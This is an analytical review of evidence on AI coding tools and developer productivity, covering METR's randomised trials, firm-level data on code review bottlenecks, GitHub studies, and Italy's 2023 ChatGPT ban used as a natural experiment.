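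Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, that means they thought they had needed 80 minutes when they had needed 119. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The economists expected a time saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%.

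The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without, but they misjudged the difference AI made to those times. In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle a little more. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and perhaps they mistook this for working faster.

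This is a problem for every survey that asks people how much time AI saves them. These developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just spent many hours on the tasks, and people who answer a questionnaire about the past year have less to go on.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much from AI, and they knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large and old. AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done, and it often produced unusable code; developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Most of these conditions don't hold for someone starting a small program from scratch, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains in that setting.

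Two other possible causes of the slowdown concern selection. Developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to join, though the researchers found no clear evidence either way. Some developers also dropped tasks, but those who dropped none by accident slowed down about as much as the rest. These problems seemed manageable in a study of 16 people who knew their code very well.

The confidence interval reflects only chance variation within this trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* uses collections of randomised trials in other fields to estimate how much results usually vary when different researchers study the same question. With this variation included, the result is a much weaker guide to what another trial would find.

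### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new.

| Trial and developers | Change in time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
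|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The 19% slowdown and the 18% speedup are not directly comparable, because the first covers all sixteen developers in the original group and the second covers only the ten who returned. Both intervals from the second trial also include zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, based mainly on conversations with them, but it calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the gain.

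Developers' dependence on AI made the trial difficult to run. During 2025 many open-source developers started using agents, which are AI programs such as Claude Code and Codex that write, run and correct code with little supervision. A growing share of developers told METR that they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Some refused to join, and others left. One developer from the first trial hesitated to return, explaining, "I really like using AI!"

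Developers who joined could still withhold particular tasks. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers whose time is worth more had less reason to take part, and $50 an hour does less to make up for a day of work without AI. METR believes that most of the refusals came from growing expectations of AI and some from the lower pay. The pay cut makes the two trials harder to compare, because developers who accept $50 may differ from those who accept $150 in ways unrelated to the tools.

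All of these choices came before tasks were randomly assigned, so the comparison between AI and no AI is still fair for the tasks that developers submitted. But it leaves out some of the people and work that METR most wanted to learn about, and over-represents developers who don't mind working without AI.

Unfinished tasks bias the estimate more, because developers left them unfinished after the tasks had been randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of easy tasks, which take two hours with or without AI, and hard tasks, which take ten hours without AI and four with it. With AI, the developer finishes everything, averaging three hours per task. Without AI, the developer finishes only the easy tasks, averaging two hours. AI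 then appears to make work 50% slower, even though it saves six hours on every hard task. Adjusting for how long each task should take, as METR did in the first trial, would remove only part of this bias.

Developers' reports of how long they worked on each task also became unreliable, because they often moved on to another task while an agent was busy. If a developer starts an agent, spends an hour on something else and then checks the result for ten minutes, the task could be recorded as taking either ten minutes or seventy. Counting all seventy makes AI look slower than it is, while counting only ten makes it look faster than it is if the developer kept breaking off from the other work to check on the agent.

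### Does the trial understate the gain?

METR expects the true gain to be larger than its estimates, because the people and tasks missing from its trial were those that developers expected AI to help most. This bias could be large even if few tasks are missing. For example, the tasks a developer holds back might take up a fifth of working time without AI. If AI shortened those tasks by 80% and all others by 5%, the trial would measure a saving of 5%, although the true saving would be 20%.

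This argument assumes that the tasks developers hold back gain more from AI than the tasks they submit. That can be true even if developers misjudge how much AI helps, as they did in the first trial. But a developer may also hold back a task because it's tedious to do by hand, or refuse to join the trial because working with AI is more pleasant, and neither reason implies that AI saves much time.

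The data METR published allow a partial test of its argument, because developers forecast the time for each task with and without AI before random assignment. In one outside reanalysis, the estimated time saving is 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This fits METR's argument, but the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after seeing that it widened the difference, and did not calculate margins of error.

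The same reanalysis also makes a larger correction, assuming that half of all the work was missing from the sample and resembled the tasks and developers that gained most. The overall saving would then be about 20%. Such calculations cannot settle the size of the saving, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the sample. For example, cutting a task from twenty hours to two saves 90% of the time, whereas the developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%.

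Other problems could make the trial overstate the gain. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI now work more slowly without it than engineers did before such tools existed. If so, part of the measured gain comes from lost practice. Whether that is a bias depends on the question. Today's developers are the right comparison for a company that wants to know what would happen if it switched off AI next month. Measuring how much AI has added since 2022 requires a comparison with developers who never had it, and hardly any are left. The argument is plausible, but the paper gives no data on how much skill developers have lost.

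Developers also told METR that they had begun to choose different tasks that suit agents. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a small program in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. This saves 90% of the time, but the gain in value is much smaller if the program was never worth ten hours of work. METR therefore distinguishes gains on the tasks people used to do, gains on the tasks they do now, and gains in the value of their work, which can differ widely. Some developers also said that work done with and without AI differed in quality, or in the amount of tests and documentation, which could bias the result either way.

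METR is probably right that its estimate understates how much time AI saves per task, since the refusals, the held-back tasks and the unfinished tasks all tend to remove work that AI would have shortened. The size of the error is unknown. Even if AI saved more time on the missing tasks, that alone would not show that developers' output rose by as much.

### Six proposals for measuring it differently

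METR proposed six ways forward, each with a drawback. One is to run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. This keeps the original question but costs more, and a few days without AI may not be representative, even if people are more willing to tolerate them.

Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks. METR expects that more people would refuse to join, since they would risk losing AI altogether. The estimate would also be less precise, because it could no longer compare the same developer's work with and without AI.

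Researchers can also observe developers without assigning anything. METR notes that Claude Code writes about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, and that records of individual sessions contain much more detail. In METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to look for an upper bound on the gain. Transcripts don't show what would have happened without the AI, so the researcher has to estimate it.

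The first trial exposed a weakness of questionnaires, but METR hopes that better questions and time-use records will help. In its survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR asked about value and speed separately, since saving time on a task is different from doing work that a team or its managers would find useful. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, and an error as large as the one in the first trial would wipe out a reported gain at the lower end of the range.

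METR also continues to test what agents can do on their own. These tests avoid the problems with human volunteers, but they don't measure how much faster people work when they have to explain the task to an agent and check its work.

The remaining proposal is to give everyone the same task. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, written by outsiders, suggests a version of this, estimating how long a task would take a person without AI and then timing someone who uses the latest tools. One example task is writing a simple program that runs JavaScript code, estimated to take 80 hours without AI. With 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost around $10,000. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the no-AI time would be a guess. If the estimate were 80 hours and the true time were 40, the apparent speed-up would be double the real one.

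### Two models and one task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. All participants had the same task, to make a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run faster, and each had eight hours of active working time.

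People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of about 1.8 times, or about 45% less working time.

The design closes several gaps in the earlier trial. Participants don't choose their tasks, so they can't hold any back. They have less reason to refuse or give up, because both groups get a capable model. Counting active human time also deals with how to treat the hours when an agent works alone, although it leaves out the cost of running the agent and the wait for its results.

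The 1.8 figure measures the gain from a better model among people who already use AI. That is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade, or to someone tracking how quickly the tools improve, but it is not the gain from adopting AI. Estimating that gain would require multiplying 1.8 by the speed-up that Opus 4.6 gives over no AI, for the same kind of people on the same task. To measure that speed-up, some people would again have to do the task without AI.

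The ratio of 1.8 also depends on the target used for comparison. Making a script faster usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so a target that people with Opus 4.6 reached after two hours instead of eight could have given a different ratio. The result also comes from one task with a clear numerical score, which lets a model try a change, time the script and try again. Much of the work in the two earlier trials, such as adding a feature to a large program that other people maintain, has no such score.

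## Coding tools and finished software at 718 firms

The trials with developers measured pull requests or time per task. Companies buy coding tools to get finished software, and faster coding may not produce much more of it, because people still have to check, test and release the code. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a task-level gain that appears in the whole firm's output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software work at 718 firms from the first lines of code to the finished feature. After firms adopted coding agents, they wrote about 30% more code, but Chen and Stratton detected no increase in finished work.

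The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events from about 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. An event might be a code change on GitHub, a meeting in Google Calendar, or progress on a task in Jira, a task tracker. Jellyfish also records the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Chen and Stratton separate assistants, which suggest code, from agents.

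Chen and Stratton treat AI adoption as a decision of the whole firm. In an earlier analysis of Copilot and Cursor, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, they dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence. Some engineers ignore the licence and others already had private accounts, so the estimate is lower than the gain for an engineer who uses the tool. If 60% of a firm's engineers used agents, for example, a 23% rise in the firm's pull requests would mean a gain of about 38% for each user. They think uneven take-up explains why their estimates are at the lower end of those in earlier work, including Sarkar (2025) and the randomised Copilot trials.

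### What the comparison assumes

In Jellyfish's raw comparison, the quarter of companies with the highest AI adoption have twice the pull request throughput of low adopters. Chen and Stratton instead use staggered difference-in-differences, comparing adopters with firms that adopt later or not at all.

Chen and Stratton defend the parallel-trends assumption by describing how firms buy software. Before engineers can use a new tool, the firm gathers information, gets approval from its security staff and lawyers, and runs a small trial. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that Chen and Stratton think have little to do with growth. If a legal backlog determines whether a firm gets agents in May or November, the November firms show what the May firms would have done without agents.

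This argument is reasonable for how long the process takes, but weaker for when it begins. A firm may start looking for a coding agent because it has just raised money and plans a new product, in which case it would have written more code anyway. Such a firm can also shorten the process by getting its lawyers to work faster.

The assumption would be more credible if early and late adopters had followed similar trends before adoption, and if a firm's past growth did not predict how long its purchase took. Purchasing records showing that the delays came from causes such as a queue for security reviews would be stronger evidence. The estimates should also change little when the comparison uses only firms that adopted a few months later, since firms that never buy a coding agent are probably unusual in other ways.

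The estimates would be too high if fast-growing firms bought agents sooner. If early adopters' pull requests would have grown 8 points more than other firms' even without agents, the effect of agents would be about 15%, not 23%. The same bias would probably inflate the estimate for finished work, so correcting it would make a large gain there even less likely. Some firms may instead buy agents because they have fallen behind on their plans, which would make the estimates too low.

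### From lines of code to finished projects

Chen and Stratton measure code by lines added, commits (saved changes) and pull requests. They measure finished work by Jira issues, which a team resolves once the code is running in the live product, and by epics, which group many issues into a project or feature.

| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12% more, not significant | 30% more |
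| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not significant | 23% more |
| Issues resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Epics resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For agents, Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12% of its earlier average. If the 30% gain in lines of code and the 23% gain in pull requests are taken at face value, at most two-fifths of the gain in code, or about half of the gain in pull requests, reached finished work. The data fit no gain in finished work, but they also fit a gain of 5%, which many software firms would be glad to have.

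Counting issues would understate the gain if firms with agents took on bigger issues. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted length did not change after adoption. This addresses the most obvious objection, but the predictions would probably miss extra tests or cleaner code that leave the task the same. When an earlier version of the paper came out, Nicholas Arcolano, head of research at Jellyfish, suggested that engineers may spend the time they save on such improvements, and that companies may be using AI for low-risk maintenance before they trust it with important features.

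### The queue for review

According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, average review time for pull requests rose by 49% after firms adopted agents, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, and pull requests did not get bigger.

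These figures go a long way towards explaining why so little extra work came out at the end. Of every 100 pull requests before agents, reviewers sent back 13 and let 87 through at once. With 23% more pull requests and a quarter of them sent back, about 31 need changes and 92 go straight through. The number that pass at the first attempt has risen by only 6%. (This treats averages across firms as if they described one typical firm, so it is only a rough guide.)

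In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both how fast engineers produce code and how good that code is when it reaches a reviewer. Either change can create a bottleneck, because faster coding sends reviewers more pull requests and worse code makes each one take longer to review. For example, a hypothetical team has four engineers who write code for 160 hours a week in total, and two senior engineers who have 40 hours a week between them for reviews, which take an hour each.

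| | Pull requests written per week | Reviews the team has time for | Pull requests finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 38 | 40 | 38 |
| Agents raise writing by 23% | 47 | 40 | 40 |
| Each review also takes 10% longer | 47 | 36 | 36 |
| Writers also take over 8 hours of reviewing | 44 | 43 | 43 |

In the second row, writing is 23% faster but the team finishes only 5% more, and seven pull requests join the queue every week. Doubling the speed of writing again would not increase what the team finishes. In the third row, the team finishes less than it did before it had agents. Its output recovers only when writers spend some of their time on review, and it then finishes 13% more than it did before agents.

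A firm can train more reviewers if the problem is volume, but Chen and Stratton argue that it would need better AI if the problem is quality. Pull requests stayed the same size while the share sent back jumped, which suggests that quality matters. Firms have tried adding reviewers, and the share of workers who review code rose by 14%. Nearly 80% of firms had also used AI review tools by March 2026, but those tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

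Reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one person could approve changes on that engineer's project, and that person looked at the work about once a week. A rule like this slows review even if the average piece of code is as good as before. Engineers may also be handing over rougher drafts because the agent wrote them, leaving reviewers to do checks that engineers used to do themselves. Review records alone can't easily separate these explanations.

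### Employment

If agents let a firm write the same software with fewer engineers, the gain could appear in staffing instead of output. Chen and Stratton looked for this in the number of people who list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn and in the number of engineers active on Jellyfish. Neither number changed significantly. The estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and of more than 13.8% in engineering employment. The second limit is loose enough to allow a 10% cut in engineers.

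Programmers fare worse in data for the whole American economy. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that employment growth in programming-heavy occupations slowed sharply after ChatGPT came out, and that the industries where programmers work do not account for the slowdown. This finding is compatible with Chen and Stratton's, because difference-in-differences removes changes that affect adopters and non-adopters alike. If every software firm hired less because managers expected AI to replace programmers, Chen and Stratton's comparison would show no effect. It would also remove the effect of anything else that hit programmers at about the same time.

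### The November revision

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026, with data up to August. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new results, which cover 445 million events at 655 firms. Agents now raise lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though Chen and Stratton call the last effect borderline.

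That estimate is above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. The two results need not conflict, because the sample of firms has changed, the agents are newer, and firms have had five more months to adjust. "Agents do not raise finished output" was never a safe summary of the August version, and it is even less safe now. Pass-through is about 38% in the newer estimates when issues are compared with pull requests, or 31% when issues are compared with lines of code.

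Pull requests take 56% longer to get approval, partly because they wait longer for a reviewer and partly because the review itself takes longer. Firms have responded much as the invented team did, cutting labour spent on coding by an estimated 22.7% and increasing labour spent on review by 43.4%. More than four-fifths of reviews come from someone who already knows the code, so it is hard for a firm to speed up review by hiring.

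Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra mistakes. If so, a company that hurried its reviewers would get more software but also more faults. Woodruff also notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages.

Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output is 57.8% higher by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Both figures are projections, and the gap between them shows how heavily a prediction can depend on review, the stage that AI has helped least.

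### Other observational studies of coding agents

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the closest comparison. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who started using AI with similar developers and following both groups over time. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. With that last group of tools, projects rose by only 50%, and releases, the versions that users can install, by 30%. Pipeline Mag reports gains of 240% in commits, 80% in projects and 30% in releases for a larger sample of over 500,000 developers.

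The gain in commits is nine times the 20% that Chen and Stratton found at firms. Some of the difference comes from how the gain is defined, because Demirer and colleagues follow people who use the tools and add up the gains from three generations of them. But selection probably explains some of it too. A developer can start using an agent when a new project begins, and commits would have jumped that month even without AI. Matching developers on past activity can't remove this bias, because past activity doesn't reflect the new project. Firms decide more slowly on a firm-wide licence, and the decision is less likely to coincide with one person's burst of work, so I expect less of this bias in the firm data.

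In both studies, gains shrink as work moves towards the user. Quartz (2026) and LeadDev report more of the steps from Demirer and colleagues' paper, in which a 741% rise in lines of code accompanied a 65% rise in pull requests and a 20% rise in releases. The number of new apps also rose, but app use did not.

Demirer and colleagues express the bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra review. They estimate 0.25 between AI-generated code and human effort, which is close to that. If code and review matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

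Y = (½·C⁻³ + ½·R⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is output, C is code and R is human review effort, all equal to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If code rises by 180%, to 2.8, and review stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code it would reach only 1.26. This illustration assumes equal weights, and the full model links several such stages.

Other researchers look for traces that agents leave in public code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found them in an estimated 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects, both new and long-established. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses such traces in a staggered difference-in-differences design, dating adoption from the month of the first pull request by an agent. Unlike a licence, a pull request shows actual use, but the first one may also coincide with the start of a busy period.

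Companies that sell engineering tools report larger differences, based on weaker comparisons. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. Their pull requests were 154% larger, whereas Chen and Stratton found no change in size. Teams that use AI heavily may have worked on bigger changes before they adopted it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, in which 45% of engineers and engineering leaders called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

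The size of the bottleneck also varies widely between projects, which an average doesn't show. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same public projects. About two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve was between projects, after allowing for the agent, the pull request and the project's recorded traits. The differences between projects were also larger for agents' pull requests than for people's. Pass-through may therefore be high at a firm whose reviewers have spare time and close to zero at one where a single engineer approves everything.

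## Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment

Firms choose when to buy coding agents, and the timing may explain part of the gain that Chen and Stratton measured. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day, so firms across the country lost access to ChatGPT regardless of their own choices. It restored access on 28 April after meeting the regulator's conditions (Chan 2023, Associated Press).

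The ban is a natural experiment because it changed who had ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to how much they gained from it. The Garante acted on privacy grounds, shortly after a security fault had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories. It gave no warning, so firms and workers had no time to prepare. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that no press article had predicted the ban.

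Researchers can therefore compare everyone in Italy with everyone in a similar country. Both groups contain ChatGPT users and people who never tried it, so the decision to adopt doesn't determine who is in which group. The comparison still assumes that outcomes in the two countries would have followed parallel trends without the ban. Like the effect of an invitation to use Copilot, the result is an average over users and non-users, so it is smaller than the average loss among users.

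### The first days of the ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the ban was still in force. They followed about 8,200 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and their preferred measure of output was whether a developer published a software release. Among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% did so on a given day. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian rate fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries, or about 50%. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

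The estimated 50% fall rests on very few releases. The sample had about 960 Italian developers who listed an organisation. About 23 of them would publish a release on a normal day, and the estimated effect is about 12 fewer. Given the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation.

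Developers probably recovered quickly by getting around the ban. On its first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale. Use of Tor bridges, another way around a block, rose by about 9% over the week. If developers spent Monday and Tuesday looking for a way back to ChatGPT, the drop in releases reflects that disruption as well as the loss of ChatGPT's help.

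A new version of the paper replaced this one a year later, with a different result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared over 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before and after the ban. They recorded whether each developer produced any output on a given day, counting commits, closed issues, closed pull requests and releases. The ban had no significant effect overall. But developers with accounts created in 2017 or later became 1.9 percentage points more likely to produce output, about 8% above their usual rate. Developers with older accounts became 0.8 percentage points less likely to close an issue on a given day, from a usual rate of about 2%.

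Losing ChatGPT seemed to help less experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong and that novices were slow to notice. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) treats the result from the ban as consistent with experiments in which AI did not help junior developers. The result conflicts with evidence from customer support, where beginners gained most, though a wrong line of code may be harder to spot than a wrong suggestion in a chat.

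I don't put much weight on the novice result. The 1.9-point gain has a standard error of 1.1. The evidence on quality is a rise in the share of closed pull requests that project owners accepted. But this share averages only 2.6% among newer accounts, which suggests that days without a pull request count as zero. If so, it would also rise when people simply closed more pull requests.

The main estimates also include separate linear trends for Italy and the comparison countries, which are hard to estimate from eight working days of data. Without these trends, the fall in closed issues across all developers almost disappears and total output in Italy rises significantly, which would imply that the ban made the average Italian developer more productive. The gain among newer accounts and the fall in closed issues among older ones remain.

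### Four weeks of the ban

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban in *Beyond Code*, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after. They matched Italian developers with others who had similar profiles and past activity. Productivity, measured as the total number of new projects, commits and pull requests, fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

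| Study | Comparison countries | Period compared | Output overall | Output of newer developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Releases down about 50% among developers with an organisation | No clear difference by account age |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant change | Up about 8% |
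| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Down 6.4% | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues found the loss among the newest quarter of accounts and no significant change among the rest, which contradicts the 2024 paper. They argue that four days are too short to show the effect on work with long cycles of coding, testing and feedback. But the length of the period can't explain the conflict, because their own largest weekly drop, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, and they report similar results using only that week. The papers also differ in their comparison countries, their matching and their treatment of trends. It won't be clear which is right about novices until someone runs both designs on the same data.

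The estimated 6.4% fall in activity may be somewhat too large. Relative to the others, Italian developers had been about 6% more active seven and eight weeks before the ban than just before it. The weekly differences before the ban drift downwards, although none is statistically significant, so the data pass the usual test for earlier trends. Averaging the weekly estimates gives a fall of about 6.4% against all eight earlier weeks but only about 4% against the last four. The second-largest drop came in the fourth week of the ban, which included Italy's Liberation Day holiday on a Tuesday. The regression allows for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off.

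The size of the estimate is also hard to interpret, because neither team could see who used ChatGPT. If a fifth of Italian developers lost access, for example, a 6.4% average fall in output would mean that each of them produced 32% less. That is more than the 26% that Cui and colleagues estimated for Copilot, a tool built for programming. Either many more than a fifth of developers already depended on ChatGPT four months after its launch, or something else in Italy caused part of the fall.

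The published margins of error don't account for the possibility that something else affected Italian developers at the time of the ban. They are calculated as if tens of thousands of developers were separate pieces of evidence, but the ban affected one country once, and a strike or a spell of good weather would also affect many Italian developers together. Kreitmeir and Raschky reran their analysis on the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, and found no similar pattern, which makes an Easter effect less likely.

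### Share prices of exposed companies

Bertomeu and colleagues looked at what investors thought the ban would cost. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms from the rest of the European Union and Britain that were in the same industry and had similar size and profitability. They counted a firm as exposed if it belonged to the information industry or to professional, scientific and technical services, because ChatGPT can do or speed up many tasks there. Their regression, leaving out the control variables, is

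Return = β₁·(Italy × Exposed) + β₂·Exposed + β₃·Italy

where Return is the change in a firm's share price, and Italy and Exposed equal 1 for firms of that kind and 0 for others. β₁ captures how much worse exposed firms did in Italy than elsewhere, beyond any difference between the countries as a whole. It was −8.7% for the ban period, and between −6.8% and −9.2% with other ways of measuring exposure.

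More than half of the 8.7% gap comes from outside Italy. Exposed firms in the comparison countries outperformed other firms there by 4.7%, so exposed Italian firms did only about 4% worse than other Italian firms. The 8.7% estimate is right only if exposed Italian firms would also have outperformed other Italian firms by 4.7% without the ban. The regression also gives larger firms more weight, and the information industry includes telecoms and media companies, so news about one or two of them could change the result.

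Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect over many years, and a month without ChatGPT could hardly have reduced those by 8.7%. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit would cut its value by about 0.6%, while a fall of 8.7% equals about 16 months of profit. Investors must have feared something that would last longer than the ban, such as strict regulation of AI in Italy. In the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, the regulator set out its conditions for lifting the ban and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them, so by then investors could see how the ban might end.

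Prices should then have recovered when access returned, but Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound over the next two months. They suggest that the ban had damaged confidence in the long-term prospects of these firms. Alternatively, part of the fall may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Two of their checks make some other explanations less likely. The result holds when they use only British firms for comparison, which matters because French, Spanish and German regulators also announced investigations that April. Exposed firms also did not fall behind when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022.

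The Italian stock market as a whole did not react significantly to the ban. Younger and smaller firms lost about 7% relative to older and larger ones. Bertomeu and colleagues infer that the ban protected established companies from rivals that ChatGPT was helping to catch up. If so, some of the value that exposed firms lost went to their competitors, so it can't be counted as lost output for the economy.

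*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, studies financial analysts, whose forecasts are at least a kind of output. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same company, so news about the company can't explain the difference. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text, as one would expect if the loss of ChatGPT was the cause. The GitHub studies have no comparable check. The abstract doesn't mention the 8.7% share-price result.

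### Losing a tool and gaining one

Some people counted in these studies as having lost ChatGPT could still use it or a substitute. VPNs were easy to find, though many companies forbid them on work devices, and GitHub Copilot remained available. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether developers switched to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages it fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They interpreted these declines as similar, and chance could explain the difference, but switching would also produce a smaller decline in the first group. Both workarounds make the ban's measured effect smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether.

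Even with a perfect ban, the loss from removing ChatGPT may not equal the gain from adopting it. People learn to use the tool over months and keep some of what they learned when they lose it overnight, as the outages at the American support centre suggested. The loss is then smaller than the original gain. It can also be larger, because a developer who has planned a project around ChatGPT has to change the plan and may be out of practice at working without it. Others may postpone the work until the tool returns.

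The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's launch. Few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then, so the studies can't measure gains that depend on reorganisation. GPT-4 was two weeks old, and developers mostly used ChatGPT by copying text in and out of a chat window. The studies estimate what a 2023 chatbot did for individuals over a few weeks. Losing today's agents would probably disrupt developers far more, given how many refused to work without AI in METR's second trial.

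### Later outages, releases and blocks

Researchers have since used shorter interruptions in a similar way, though not to measure the output of firms. *AIDA* (2026) presents a registry of 709 disruptions at 17 AI vendors and uses it to study automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. In hours when OpenAI's services were down, traders released new trading programs at 0.68 times the normal rate, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.94. Trades by programs already running stayed at 0.99 times normal during outages across all vendors. Releases rose to about twice the normal rate after an outage, although that estimate is imprecise. This suggests that traders postponed much of the work rather than abandoning it. Coincidence is also a less likely explanation with hundreds of outages than with a single ban.

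*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock-market hours. It compares trading in each stock during an outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five days. The outcome is how small investors trade, so the study does not estimate productivity.

Staggered releases measure a gain directly. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. According to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), the tool changed the text of petitions but not their success. The design is similar to the Italian one, except that access was added rather than removed. It has the same weakness, because the result depends on how Australia would have compared with the other three countries without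 the tool.

*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) also studies the arrival of ChatGPT, using GitHub data and a form of difference-in-differences that weights the comparison group to resemble the treated group before that arrival. Weighting can only partly correct for differences between countries, because those without ChatGPT included China, Iran and Russia, which differ from the rest in many ways that affect software work.

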